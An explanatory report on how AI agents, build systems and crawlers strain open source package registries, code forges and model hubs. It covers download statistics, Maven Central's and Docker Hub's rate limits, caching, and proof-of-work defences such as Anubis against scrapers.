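# AI agent traffic and the strain on open source registries, code hosts and model hubs

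## How registries, code hosts and model hubs work, and how agents use them

Package registries, code hosts and model hubs are public services that store the shared parts of software and deliver them over the internet. A package registry stores packages, or bundles of ready-made code, and delivers them to the tools that install them. PyPI does this for Python, npm for JavaScript, RubyGems for Ruby, crates.io for Rust, Maven Central for Java and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. A code host, such as GitHub or Codeberg, stores source code with its history and lets people propose changes to it. A model hub stores AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face runs the best-known one.

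Programmers built these services for other programmers. In the mid-2020s, AI agents began using them in large numbers too. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can execute commands and act on other services without anyone approving each step. A coding agent can download packages, copy code, propose changes and publish its own packages, all much faster than a person can. The people who run the services, some in very small teams, report that both they and their machines are under strain. The agents' share of that strain is harder to establish, because the same servers also handle requests from automated builds, web crawlers and human attackers.

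Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* reports about 9.8 trillion downloads from Maven Central, PyPI, npm and NuGet in 2025, or roughly 310,000 a second. npm served 7.97 trillion of them, Maven Central 839 billion, PyPI 805 billion and NuGet 223 billion. Downloads grew by 65 per cent in a year at npm, 51 per cent at PyPI, 19 per cent at Maven Central and 17 per cent at NuGet. The totals are this high partly because of dependencies, the packages that a piece of software needs in order to run. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a single install command may fetch hundreds of packages.

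### Who runs the services

Only some of these services depend on volunteers and donations. Microsoft owns GitHub, which owns npm, the source of about four fifths of the downloads in Sonatype's total. Sonatype, which sells dependency management tools, runs Maven Central. Hugging Face is a company with investors and paying customers.

PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io belong to nonprofits: the Python Software Foundation, Ruby Central and the Rust Foundation. The registries' joint statement of May 2026, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), describes a sector that relies on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers. That description fits the nonprofits well but fits npm, which Microsoft owns through GitHub, poorly. The statement counts npm among the registries, although neither Microsoft nor GitHub signed it.

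According to PyPI (2026), one person worked full time on the Python Software Foundation's infrastructure in August 2026. One and a half full-time employees handled new features, security reports and daily maintenance for PyPI, and one more answered support requests. Amazon's credits paid nearly the whole server bill, and the content delivery company Fastly donated its service.

Volunteers did most of the work to maintain and operate RubyGems.org for most of its existence, according to the news site LWN. Memberships, corporate sponsors and grants now fund RubyGems, which also relies on donated infrastructure, according to the *RubyGems Funding Model* from Ruby Central, which began in 2001 as a conference organiser.

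A flood of requests that costs Microsoft some money may take up the whole working week of the only person at a nonprofit who can deal with it.

### One agent task, step by step

When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open source Python library, the agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, so that a mistake cannot wreck the user's machine or expose passwords. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) recommends sandboxing as a sensible default. The sandbox often starts almost empty.

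The agent first clones the repository, copying the library's code and history from the code host. A server there works out which pieces of the history to send and packs them for transfer. This uses processor time as well as bandwidth, without involving the host's staff.

Next an install tool works out the dependencies. Python's standard tool is pip, and a newer one, uv, is gaining on it. The tool reads the library's list of dependencies, fetches an index page of available versions for each from PyPI, picks a version, reads what that version needs, and continues until it has a set of versions that work together. A content delivery network, a worldwide set of servers that hold copies of files close to users, answers nearly all of these requests. When a developer uploads a new release, PyPI instructs the network to discard the old index page so that its copies stay current. One participant in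 the forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration* noted that uv might make a dozen requests for package information where pip makes one.

Package files are the easiest thing to serve because a published file does not change, so copies of it stay valid. PyPI handles about thirteen billion requests a day, including file downloads, and sends out around 10 petabytes of packages. Fastly answers just under 99 per cent of the requests from its own copies. PyPI says about one request in seventy reaches its own servers, mainly uploads, logins and account changes, which no copy can answer.

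The agent runs the library's tests inside the sandbox, which puts no load on outside servers unless the tests need something from them. The tests for a machine learning library may fetch a model from a hub. Model files are often hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes, so needlessly downloading one again uses far more bandwidth than doing the same with an ordinary package.

If the tests fail, the agent edits the code and tries again, perhaps in a new sandbox. A programmer's laptop reuses the packages from the last install, but a discarded sandbox's packages are lost, so an agent can end up downloading the same ones many times. For a hypothetical project with 200 dependencies, fifty test runs on one laptop may need 200 downloads, while fifty runs in fresh sandboxes need 10,000. Runtime, a sandbox vendor, describes this repeated installation as a drawback of short-lived sandboxes. Some sandboxes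 last longer, and an organisation can also give each new one a prepared set of packages. A prepared set has limits because, as *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* (Husain, 2026) points out, an agent may work for hours or days and change its environment's dependencies along the way.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers merge its change. The code host stores the proposal in a database and notifies people. In many projects it also starts continuous integration (CI), an automated process that fetches the dependencies, compiles the software and tests it on every change, so the registry may serve the same packages again. Someone then has to review the change. A volunteer may need an evening to find out that a proposal is wrong, even if the agent produced it in a few minutes.

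The last step is publishing a new release, which a delivery network can't handle with cached copies. The registry has to check the publisher's identity and right to the name, validate the file, store it and update the index. It may also scan the file for malicious code. Most uploads go through without human review, but a person has to examine suspicious ones, resolve disputes over names and handle requests from publishers who have lost access to their accounts.

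### Reading, writing and attack

The steps of that task put very different burdens on an operator. There are trillions of downloads, but each one only reads data and uses almost no resources. Uploads and pull requests are much rarer, but they write data, and each one can tie up a database or take a person's time. By Sonatype's figures, the four large registries took in about 18.4 million releases in 2025, or one for every half a million or more downloads. A tenfold rise in downloads is mostly a bandwidth problem, but a tenfold rise in uploads may require more staff, and donated bandwidth does not help with that.

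Reading still puts load on a registry. Willison's *Powering the Python Package Index in 2021*, citing a post by Dustin Ingram, reported that PyPI sent out nearly 900 terabytes a day in 2021. It now sends out 10 petabytes a day, about eleven times as much. In the year to July 2026, PyPI's use of computing, search and load balancing rose by between 30 and 80 per cent, which its operators attribute to both people and machines. They say the old design assumed a human who decides to run an install command some number of times a day.

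The obvious remedy is a local cache, a copy of packages that the user's organisation keeps so that repeated installs do not reach the public registry. Setting one up can take one line of configuration for a single build system, but it is harder for a whole company. In the forum thread on PyPI statistics, a former operator of such a cache explained that Amazon often releases a group of Python packages that need one another's newest versions, and that the install tool cannot find a working combination if the cache has only some of them. A cache may also keep serving a release that its publisher has withdrawn. PyPI avoids both problems by notifying Fastly of every change, which it could hardly do for thousands of private caches.

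An attacker can publish a harmful package, or a harmful release of a trusted one, and rely on other people's automation to download it. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, the harmful release stayed on PyPI for only a few hours. RedMonk reports that it was still downloaded more than 119,000 times because automated systems installed the latest version. Not all of those downloads reached victims, since mirrors and security scanners also download new releases. But even when a registry removes malware within hours, it can be too late to stop automated systems from installing it.

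Several attacks depend on names alone. Typosquatting means publishing a harmful package under a name close to a real one, so that people who mistype the real name install it. Slopsquatting means publishing one under a name that AI models tend to invent. Dependency confusion means publishing a package on a public registry under the name of a company's private package, so that the company's install tools fetch the public one by mistake. Other attacks target the registry and its accounts. According to Fastly, PyPI's small infrastructure team has had to watch for problems including abusive sign-ups, attempts to take over publishers' accounts and scraping tools that overload the servers.

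### Agents, build systems and crawlers

Build systems, crawlers and agents all send requests automatically, but they behave differently. A build system follows a fixed script and fetches much the same packages on every run. A crawler copies web pages in bulk, for a search engine or for training data, and requests obscure pages that a content delivery network is unlikely to have cached. An agent chooses each command based on the last result. It can install a package that none of the project's files mention, or request one that does not exist.

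Server logs show little about whether a person or an agent made a request. With each request, the client program sends a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the program but can be false. When an agent runs pip, PyPI receives pip's string, just as it would if a person typed the same command. *pre-PEP*, a draft proposal for a common format by a developer with the handle cosmicexplorer, explains that pip adds details of the Python installation and its environment, and a flag for build systems. pip sets that flag by guesswork from its surroundings. The proposed format would let build systems identify themselves explicitly, but it has no field for agents. uv adopted pip's scheme. The source code of an early version, in Docs.rs' *uv-client 0.0.5*, lists ten fields, including one for build systems but none for agents.

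Even the build-system flag gives unreliable numbers. In the forum thread, one participant remembered a talk as saying that build systems made more than 80 per cent of PyPI's downloads, but another checked the recording and found 27 per cent, for a single day. The flagged share also varied from month to month, between 10 and 30 per cent for Wagtail, a Python system for running websites, and between 20 and 50 per cent for the web framework FastAPI. Tools that lack the flag do not account for most of the unflagged downloads, because pip and uv together made about 96 per cent of all downloads on a day that the thread examined. Some of the unflagged requests presumably come from people, some come from build systems that pip failed to recognise, and some may come from agents.

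Even a better flag would not resolve how to count requests that agents cause indirectly. If an agent opens a pull request and the project's build system then downloads 200 packages, the build system made the requests, but the agent caused them. PyPI's operators list both agents that install packages on someone's behalf and the builds of projects that people and agents create among the causes of growth, but they do not divide the growth between the two.

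Download counts for a single package are also unreliable. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them highly inaccurate because caches lower them, scripts inflate them, and private mirrors can do either. In early May 2026, daily npm installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week, then fell back. Amplifying, which tracks these figures, warns that such a jump can come from new users or from one build system fetching the package thousands of times.

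Agent traffic is clearer on ordinary websites, where agents are still scarce. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, classified 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2 per cent were agents browsing for a person, while 44 per cent were other bots. Packer sells a detection service, so had no commercial reason to find so few agents. The count includes only agents that open web pages, so it misses coding agents that run install commands in a sandbox. It is a good reason not to call all automated traffic "agents", but it doesn't provide an estimate of agent traffic to registries.

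Operators have mostly described agents as a secondary cause of the strain. In their open letter of September 2025, as reproduced in LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, they blamed the load on build systems, dependency scanners and short-lived container builds, and said generative and agentic AI were making an existing problem worse. By May 2026 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, was listing AI-driven demand first, but as one of several pressures, alongside bot traffic, automated publishing, security reports and abuse. Neither text states what share of the load comes from agents.

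Some programs on the user's side can detect an agent because many agents set environment variables when they run commands. Microsoft's *CodingAgentDetector.cs*, part of a tool for .NET developers, checks for variables such as CLAUDECODE. The tool records the result in its own usage statistics, and a registry receives it only if the install tool sends it.

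## Maven Central: rate limits for the heaviest users

Registry operators can see which network addresses requests come from, but they can't tell from their logs how many come from agents. Sonatype, which runs the Java registry Maven Central, has published figures since 2024 on which addresses its requests come from, and has used those figures to decide whose downloads to slow down or block.

Automation strained Maven Central long before coding agents existed. In the autumn of 2008, its 100-megabit internet connection filled up every hour on the hour, and users' downloads slowed or failed. Sonatype (2008) traced the spikes to a 28-megabyte index file. One tool had a bug that made it download the whole file every time it checked for updates. By default, each installed copy checked every five hours, on the hour, although the file changed only once a week. Sending the file once took the full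 connection at least 2.2 seconds, so 270 to 400 downloads would fill the 10 to 15 minutes that a spike lasted. Sonatype blocked the tool from downloading the file until its makers fixed the bug, and traffic fell at once.

*Help Maintain Central* (Sonatype, 2008) reported that Maven Central was handling about four million requests a day and asked companies to run a local cache, which Sonatype calls a "repository manager". In 2025 the registry served an average of 2.3 billion downloads a day, and Sonatype was still giving the same advice.

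### Where the downloads come from

In June 2024, Sonatype's *Maven Central and the tragedy of the commons* reported that 1 per cent of IP addresses used 83 per cent of the registry's bandwidth. On average, each of those addresses, which can identify a machine or a network, used about 480 times as much bandwidth as an address outside that 1 per cent. Brian Fox, the Sonatype co-founder and chief technology officer who wrote the post, also attributed 75 per cent of all traffic to customers of the largest cloud companies.

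Fox gave similar figures in a talk in early 2026. Less than 1 per cent of addresses accounted for 82 per cent of use, and the three largest cloud companies for 80 per cent of traffic, according to the news report *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026). Sonatype's annual report of January 2026 counted requests instead of bandwidth. The three cloud companies made more than 108 billion requests and everyone else about 17 billion, so over 86 per cent of downloads came from the clouds, which had 32.5 per cent of the addresses. Sonatype's report does not give the period, but the total of about 125 billion requests would be a little under two months of traffic at the average rate for 2025.

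One per cent of IP addresses is not the same as one per cent of users. A large company may send requests from thousands of addresses, while a hosted build service may send requests for thousands of customers from one address. Fox warned in the 2026 talk that "IP addresses don't represent people", but has also written on Mastodon, as brian_fox, that 1 per cent of "users" consumed 83 per cent of the bandwidth.

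Only Sonatype has the logs behind these figures, and it has a commercial reason to stress the kind of waste that a cache can fix. It sells a caching product, Nexus Repository, and recommends it on its help page for blocked users, *I do not have a repository manager*. Such's *Using Sonatype Nexus Repository With the New Docker Hub Rate Limits* also presented Nexus as a way to cope with the tighter download limits that the software company Docker planned for 2025. But Docker had found a similar concentration in its own logs in 2020, and build companies that Sonatype blocked have since found that caches removed most of their traffic.

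### What the figures show about agents

Sonatype's figures show that most of Maven Central's downloads come from automation in data centres, but they are weak evidence about agents. The 83 per cent figure dates from June 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the early 2026 figure is almost the same. The cloud share seems to have risen, from 75 to 80 to 86 per cent, but Sonatype measured it in different ways, and cloud traffic includes ordinary builds, security scanners and company servers as well as agents' sandboxes.

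One of the heaviest users Sonatype has described was a fleet of data-analysis clusters, groups of servers that work on large datasets together. The fleet had nothing to do with agents or building software. According to Sonatype's *I already have a repository manager*, each new cluster downloaded its Java packages again when it started, and the fleet fetched the same 1,000 or so packages about 80 million times a week. At that rate all year, it would account for roughly 0.5 per cent of Maven Central's downloads.

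The argument that agents matter has to be based on how they work. Each fresh sandbox starts almost as empty as those clusters did. If each one downloaded 800 packages directly from Maven Central, about 29,000 sandboxes a day would make up 1 per cent of the registry's downloads, and 290,000 would make up 10 per cent. A few large companies running agents on Java code could reach those numbers, but nobody has published a count of such sandboxes or said how many use a cache.

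Others have made stronger claims about agents. In a May 2026 follow-up to the registries' open letter of September 2025, OpenSSF wrote that pressure on registries had since grown and that AI coding agents and tools had amplified it. Thabang Mashologu is marketing chief of the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors. The summary of his appearance on Techstrong TV's *Why AI Agents Are Redefining the Open Source Supply Chain* put agents' requests to registries like Open VSX at "20 times the rate of human developers". That could mean that each agent makes 20 times as many requests as a person, or that all agents together make 20 times as many as all human developers. If it means the first, it doesn't show what share of total requests comes from agents.

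### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how many requests one client may make in a given time. Operators can apply one without knowing whether a client is an agent, because it requires only a way to tell clients apart and a rule for when to refuse a request.

The token bucket is a common rate-limiting rule. The server keeps a counter, the "bucket", for each client. It holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. Over any *t* seconds, a client starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more, so the server accepts at most *b + rt* of its requests.

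The capacity *b* sets how large a burst the server will accept, and the refill rate *r* caps the long-run average rate. With *b* = 1,000 and *r* = 10 per second, a client with a full bucket can make 1,000 requests at once and up to 1,600 within a minute. Over a day it can't average much more than 10 a second. A build that fetches 800 packages and then stops stays within both limits. A fleet that starts one such build every minute needs more than 13 requests a second, so it soon empties the bucket, and some of its builds fail.

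A server usually refuses requests over the limit with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. Docker Hub, Docker's registry, also sends headers that show how close a client is to its limit. In an example from Docker's documentation, they give a limit of 100 downloads per 21,600 seconds (six hours), with 20 remaining. A program can use these headers to slow down before the server refuses a request.

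Badly written programs can make an overload worse by retrying too soon. If a server refuses 10,000 clients at the same moment and each tries again one second later, all 10,000 requests arrive together again. The usual remedy is for each client to wait a random time, chosen from a range that grows with each failure. After its *k*-th failure, a client might wait between zero and 2^*k* seconds, up to a maximum such as a minute. After the fifth failure, the 10,000 retries are spread over 32 seconds, or about 310 a second. Random timing would also have helped in 2008, when every copy of the faulty tool contacted Maven Central on the hour.

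Random delays in the install tool may not be enough when an agent controls it. An agent that responds to a failed build by rerunning it or starting a new sandbox begins a new round of requests, and the waiting time resets to its minimum. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* warns that more retries usually make the problem worse.

Deciding who counts as one client is harder. Anyone can download from Maven Central without an account, so Sonatype has to rely mainly on IP addresses. Companies and hosted build services often send traffic from many machines through one shared address, and a limit on that address can block people who have made only a few requests. Conversely, if each address has its own bucket, a company with *n* addresses can make *n*(*b + rt*) requests, so 1,000 addresses give it 1,000 times the allowance of one.

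Operators can group addresses to reduce the second problem. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, Docker Hub counts a whole block of addresses as one client, because one customer often controls the block and could otherwise use a new address for every request. Operators can also require accounts or proof-of-work checks, which make each visitor's machine do a small calculation before it gets a page. Sonatype treats deliberate evasion, such as rotating addresses or sending a false user-agent string, as abuse and responds with a 403 ("Forbidden") instead of a 429.

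### From slower downloads to 30-day blocks

Sonatype would have had to identify its heaviest users before it could ask them to download less. Fox wrote in 2024 that this was largely impossible because an IP address usually identified only a cloud or telecoms company, not its customer. When asked on Mastodon who the heavy users were, Fox replied that Sonatype probably wouldn't know "until throttling happens and they pop their head up".

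In June 2024 Sonatype announced that it would start throttling individual IP addresses within weeks. It planned to slow downloads where it could, so that builds would take longer but still finish, and to send 429 replies in some cases.

A year later, in June 2025, Sonatype's *Beyond IPs* described how some organisations were getting around those limits, though the company did not think they had planned to. They were downloading the same components more than half a million times a month, and doing so for thousands of components. Their requests came from hundreds or thousands of addresses, so no single address stood out. Sonatype began to link addresses to the organisations behind them and to throttle an organisation once its combined traffic passed a threshold.

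The January 2026 report found that many of the organisations with the most repeated downloads used only one address or a handful. A limit on each address can catch these organisations, but catching those that use thousands of addresses requires a limit on the whole organisation.

Enforcement became more visible in spring 2026, as Sonatype moved to a new content delivery network. In late April it began limiting Bitrise, which builds mobile apps for other companies, and some customers' Android builds failed. Bitrise's *Open source registries are changing* (2026) calls this an unexpected result of an operational change at Sonatype. Customers of CircleCI, another hosted build service, had the same problem in May. CircleCI's *Investigating — Build failures for jobs pulling dependencies from Maven Central* reports that Sonatype exempted CircleCI's dedicated addresses and temporarily stopped blocking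 new ones automatically.

The clearest account of a block is *Cloud builds are failing with 429 Too Many Requests error* (2026), a post-mortem by Harness, which also runs builds for its customers. On 17 June 2026, requests from many Harness customers together pushed a shared address over Sonatype's newly lowered limit. Sonatype's systems blocked the address for about 30 minutes, and every build that used it and needed packages from Maven Central failed, however few requests each customer had made. Harness says it first moved affected customers to regions whose addresses had not reached the limit. It then gave Sonatype a list of its addresses, and Sonatype replaced the block with a warning.

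Fox was right that heavy users would come forward once Sonatype limited them. In these cases, though, they were hosting companies, which do not write their customers' build files and can't simply tell those customers to download less. Sonatype has since acknowledged the difficulty. In *I am an infrastructure provider, CI provider, cloud provider, security vendor*, it asks such companies to get in touch directly and describes rate limits without that contact as "a blunt signal". Harness is also negotiating a commercial agreement for higher limits.

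Sonatype currently limits only the top few percent of traffic patterns, but it says it will lower the thresholds over time. The first blocks are short, and they get longer, up to 30 days, if the same pattern continues for days or weeks. Access returns automatically when a block ends. Sonatype says it made the early blocks short to give organisations time to find the cause, but that many do not investigate until the blocks become disruptive.

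It is unclear how fully the limits by organisation work. According to Sonatype's *429* support page, staff can look up blocks only by IP address, not by organisation, project or account name. Harness also described the rule that stopped its builds as a limit on addresses. Sonatype may still group addresses automatically, but a blocked company has to work out which of its addresses caused the block before it can get help. That may be impossible for someone on a shared platform, according to Sonatype's *I think I am being grouped with other traffic*.

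There is little evidence of the limits' overall effect. Sonatype credits them with slowing Maven Central's download growth slightly in 2025, to 19 per cent, but its report does not compare the throttled users' traffic before and after. The top 1 per cent of addresses accounted for almost the same share of use in early 2026 as in June 2024. If the limits had halved those addresses' traffic and all other traffic had stayed the same, their share would have fallen from 83 to about 71 per cent. The stricter enforcement began after the latest of these figures, so it may have had a larger effect.

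Sonatype has applied the same approach to publishing. Over a recent 90-day period, a tenth of the namespaces, the name prefixes under which publishers release packages, accounted for more than 88 per cent of new files and 90 per cent of the storage for new releases. Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* therefore sets monthly limits at about the level where the top 10 per cent of publishers begin, which was 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or seven releases when it published the figures. Publishers who exceed a limit have 30 days before Sonatype refuses new releases, and open source projects can ask for an exemption. Sonatype extended the timetable after feedback from publishers. Sonatype (2026) also promised that any organisation that asks for an exception before the limits begin will get a decision before they apply to it. Limiting an organisation's publishing is much easier than limiting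 its downloads because publishers have accounts.

### What a cache saves, and why many users have none

The download limits are meant to get heavy users to set up caches. Suppose a company starts 10,000 fresh sandboxes that each need the same 800 packages. Without a cache, Maven Central receives 10,000 × 800 = 8 million requests. With a shared local cache, it receives about 800, because the cache fetches each package once and gives the other 9,999 sandboxes the stored copy.

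The actual saving would be somewhat smaller. Different projects need different versions, the cache has to check occasionally for new releases, and several sandboxes may request the same package before the first copy arrives. The company also has to run a server that can handle the 8 million requests. But the cache can keep package files indefinitely, since published versions do not change.

After Sonatype's limits took hold, Bitrise put a cache in the same data centre as its build machines and turned it on for every customer. It measured a 98.9 per cent fall in requests to Maven Central and a 2,000-fold fall in the amount of data. The larger fall in data suggests that most of the remaining requests were for small files, such as lists of versions. The cache also cut 38 seconds from the median build of the DuckDuckGo Android app, which Bitrise uses as a test case. Bitrise sells the service,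 so it had a reason to publicise good results, but a reduction in traffic of this size is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

One reason large companies do without caches is that they would have to pay to set up and maintain them, while the registry pays for most of the waste from repeated downloads. A build that downloads everything again may be a little slower, but it works, and the company gets no bill for the downloads. Fox calls this a transfer of costs in Sonatype's *Open is Not Costless* (April 2026). The post also describes rate limiting as a necessary "emergency brake" that does not change the incentives.

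Many companies that have a cache don't use it for every download. Sonatype calls the requests that bypass it "shadow downloads". A developer may copy an old project whose files point straight to Maven Central, or a temporary build machine may start without the company's settings. Security scanners are another common source. Sonatype has found some that download the same packages thousands or tens of thousands of times a day, and these downloads may not appear in any build log. If shadow downloads leave through the same address as the cache's requests, a block on that address stops both. Sonatype says that in its investigations so far, the cache itself has never been the cause.

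The default settings of popular tools make this worse. Maven and Gradle, the two main build tools for Java, account for 81.1 per cent of Maven Central's traffic, according to Sonatype. Gradle checks more often whether its copies are current, and companies often run it in short-lived containers, which start with no copies. Sonatype also says that getting every Gradle project in a large organisation to use the same cache is nearly impossible, because Gradle lacks a strong system of central settings. That claim seems too strong, since Sonatype's own troubleshooting guide tells companies to check that each build machine has the right Gradle settings file. Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment* adds that React Native, a framework for mobile apps, wrote Maven Central's address into every build.

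Hosting companies can solve much of this by making the cache automatic. Bitrise's customers did not have to change anything. CircleCI's customers had to add an experimental cache command to each job, though the company said it planned to make the configuration automatic later. Companies that run agents face the same choice, and because an agent usually follows the settings in its sandbox, whoever prepares the sandbox can point the install tools at a cache before the agent starts. Sonatype also asks companies whose tools download Java packages to cache repeated requests, let customers choose a local cache and identify the tool clearly in its user-agent string.

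### Docker Hub's limits

Docker Hub made a similar change in 2020. It stores container images, which bundle a program with the system files it needs to run. Docker (2020) found that 1 per cent of its anonymous users made roughly 30 per cent of all downloads. Docker limited anonymous users to 100 downloads every six hours per address, and free account holders to 200. It expected the limits to affect about 1.5 per cent of the addresses that used the service each day, or some 40,000.

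A Docker image consists of several layers, and one pull fetches a list of the layers and then any that the user does not already have. Docker had previously monitored layers because they corresponded most closely to bandwidth, but users objected that they could not easily predict how many an image would have. Docker therefore based its limit on requests for the list. This made the limit easier to understand but less accurate as a measure of cost, because a pull of a few megabytes counts the same as one of more than a gigabyte.

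Docker introduced the limits gradually. For anonymous users, Docker (2020) scheduled a limit of 500 pulls on 12 November, 250 during a twelve-hour trial on 16 November, and 100 from 18 November. Docker reported that short trials of full enforcement helped customers discover that they depended on the service. Some found faulty processes that were downloading an image every three seconds, or 28,800 times a day.

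The limits of 100 and 200 pulls still apply, although Docker planned to replace them on 1 April 2025 with hourly limits of 10 pulls for anonymous users and 100 for free accounts. Over six hours, this would have lowered the limit for anonymous users to 60 pulls and raised it for free accounts to 600. Docker (2025) did not enforce the change and promised at least six months' notice of any future one. Paying customers originally had a limit of 50,000 pulls a day but now have no fixed limit.

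Docker Hub has an advantage over Maven Central because users who log in to an account get a personal allowance instead of sharing one with everyone at the same IP address. They can still be affected by others at that address, because Docker Hub has a separate abuse limit of thousands of requests a minute per IP address, which also applies to logged-in and paying users. Docker warns that customers of hosted build services can collectively reach this limit.

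If each of the 10,000 sandboxes in the earlier example pulled one image anonymously through the same IP address, Docker Hub's published limits would allow 400 pulls a day, so starting them all would take 25 days. A company that wanted them all running the same afternoon would have to cache the image or pay Docker.

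## Volunteer-run code forges: AI crawlers and proof-of-work checks

Since early 2025, small code hosts, often called forges, have faced crawlers that send only a few requests from each IP address, so per-address rate limits do not stop them.

SourceHut is a small company funded by user subscriptions. Codeberg belongs to a nonprofit association and runs on donations. GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, runs its own forge on GitLab software. Amazon gives it server credits, according to Veri's *Infrastructure Update*, but GNOME still has to keep its use of them within limits.

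In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), reported spending 20 to 100 per cent of each week dealing with crawlers over the previous few months. SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week. DeVault had to review the site's defences several times a day, and important work was delayed by weeks or months.

SourceHut (2025) opened an incident notice on 17 March and closed it 168.5 hours later. The status page counts all of that time as downtime, although the notice describes a service that still worked for most purposes. SourceHut wrote in the notice that "we are running out of ideas". During that week it blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, and put some pages behind Nepenthes, a program that leads crawlers into an endless maze of fake pages.

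GNOME and Codeberg have given fewer numbers. A reply in the GNOME forum thread *Anime girl on Gnome GitLab* says scrapers had caused "significant downtime". Some people have given up hosting their own repositories. In *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes moving a set of repositories to GitHub and GitLab, but the crawlers kept requesting the old pages. The server could handle sending millions of "not found" replies, but the log of those replies filled the disk and took the machine down.

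### Why a forge is costly to crawl

A forge builds many of its pages only when someone requests them, whereas a registry's package files already exist. To show the page for a commit (one recorded change), the server finds the old and new versions of the files, compares them line by line and turns the result into a web page.

A modest repository with 10,000 commits and 500 files has 10,000 commit pages. It also has a page for each file at each commit, which makes 10,000 × 500 = 5 million. "Blame" pages, which show who last changed each line, add another 5 million. If the forge can compare any two commits, comparisons add 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million. Nobody has ever opened most of these pages, so no cache holds copies of them.

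According to Codeberg's *Protecting Our FLOSS Commons from LLMs*, crawlers also request every filtered version of a project's issue list, where people report bugs. Ten on/off filters give 2^10 = 1,024 versions of one list, each requiring a database query. Codeberg points out that anyone who wants the code can get it with a single clone command.

The best measurements come from git.kernel.org, where the Linux Foundation hosts the code of the Linux kernel. The site has more money and staff than the small forges, but its pages work the same way. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports that cloning the kernel and reading through its history takes about 200 seconds of processor time. Fetching the same 1.48 million commits as web pages takes 280 hours of processor time, or 0.7 seconds a page, which is about 5,000 times as much. The article's larger ratio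 of 4.6 million compares one clone with scraping all 922 copies of the repository on the server, which share most of their history.

In August 2026, kernel.org received about six million requests a day for commit pages, according to Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*. Producing pages for scrapers kept 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores busy. Clones used about 10 cores and legitimate browsing 2.5, according to Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026). These figures are consistent, since 14 cores can produce about 1.8 million such pages a day and about a third of the six million requests, or two million, got past the site's defences.

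### Why ordinary blocks fail

Websites traditionally restrict crawlers with robots.txt, a text file that lists which programs should stay away from which pages. Crawlers are expected to read the file first and skip those pages, but nothing forces them to. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) reprints SourceHut's file, which allows search engines and archives but disallows "Anything used to feed a machine learning model". The crawlers ignored it and requested even the pages that take the most server resources to produce, such as blame pages.

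Blocking by user-agent string did not help, because the crawlers at SourceHut sent random strings that real browsers also use.

Blocking IP addresses also failed, because the crawlers hitting SourceHut used tens of thousands of them, mostly on home connections, and no address made more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. Proxy companies sell this kind of access by routing customers' requests through other people's computers, phones and televisions, sometimes without the owners' knowledge.

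Kernel.org first banned scrapers' individual addresses. When the scrapers spread across more addresses, it banned whole networks, and they moved to millions of home and mobile connections. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel.org administrator, found that a scraper's address typically made three to five requests and never came back. He can recognise scrapers afterwards from the age and mix of the commits they requested, but by then blocking their addresses has no effect.

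The volunteers who run the forge for GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell language, had a rare success against bots in August 2026. Magnus Viernickel found requests from 1.4 million addresses in about one day of logs. Limiting each address to ten requests a day would still have allowed 14 million requests daily. But every request used the string "Lightpanda/1.0", the name of a browser for automated use, so Viernickel could block them at once. The forge's bot filter had missed them because its rule spelled the name with a capital P. Viernickel accused SpaceX of taking part because 21,000 of the addresses belonged to it, but those may have been the connections of customers of Starlink, SpaceX's home internet service.

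### How Anubis works

In January 2025, Amazon's crawler overwhelmed a Git server belonging to the programmer Xe Iaso. Iaso responded by writing Anubis, a reverse proxy, which is a program that receives each request before the web server does. Anubis refuses known bots and gives most visitors that look like browsers a small puzzle. SourceHut, Codeberg, GNOME and kernel.org adopted it.

The puzzle page contains a random string *c*, a difficulty *d* and a short JavaScript program. The program adds a number *n* to the end of *c* and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. SHA-256 turns any text into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a way to predict the output without doing the calculation. If the hash starts with *d* zeros when written in hexadecimal, the browser has solved the puzzle. Otherwise it tries another *n*.

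The browser sends its answer to Anubis, which checks it with a single hash. Anubis then issues a signed cookie that lets the browser open more pages without a new puzzle until the cookie expires.

A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so each try succeeds with probability 1/16^*d*, and the browser needs 16^*d* tries on average. Each extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder. About 5 per cent of visitors need more than three times the average number of tries.

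The table shows the cost for four and five zeros, assuming that a recent phone makes 100,000 tries a second in its browser and an old one makes 10,000. A crawler can make 100,000 tries a second on each server core with an ordinary browser, or 5 million with a purpose-built program. The price of one cent per core-hour comes from a Hacker News discussion that frontpage copied.

| | Four zeros | Five zeros |
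|---|---|---|
| Average number of tries | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| One visit, recent phone | 0.7 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One visit, old phone | 7 seconds | 105 seconds |
| A million visits, crawler with ordinary browsers | 182 core-hours, $1.82 | 2,913 core-hours, $29 |
| A million visits, crawler with purpose-built program | 3.6 core-hours, 4 cents | 58 core-hours, 58 cents |

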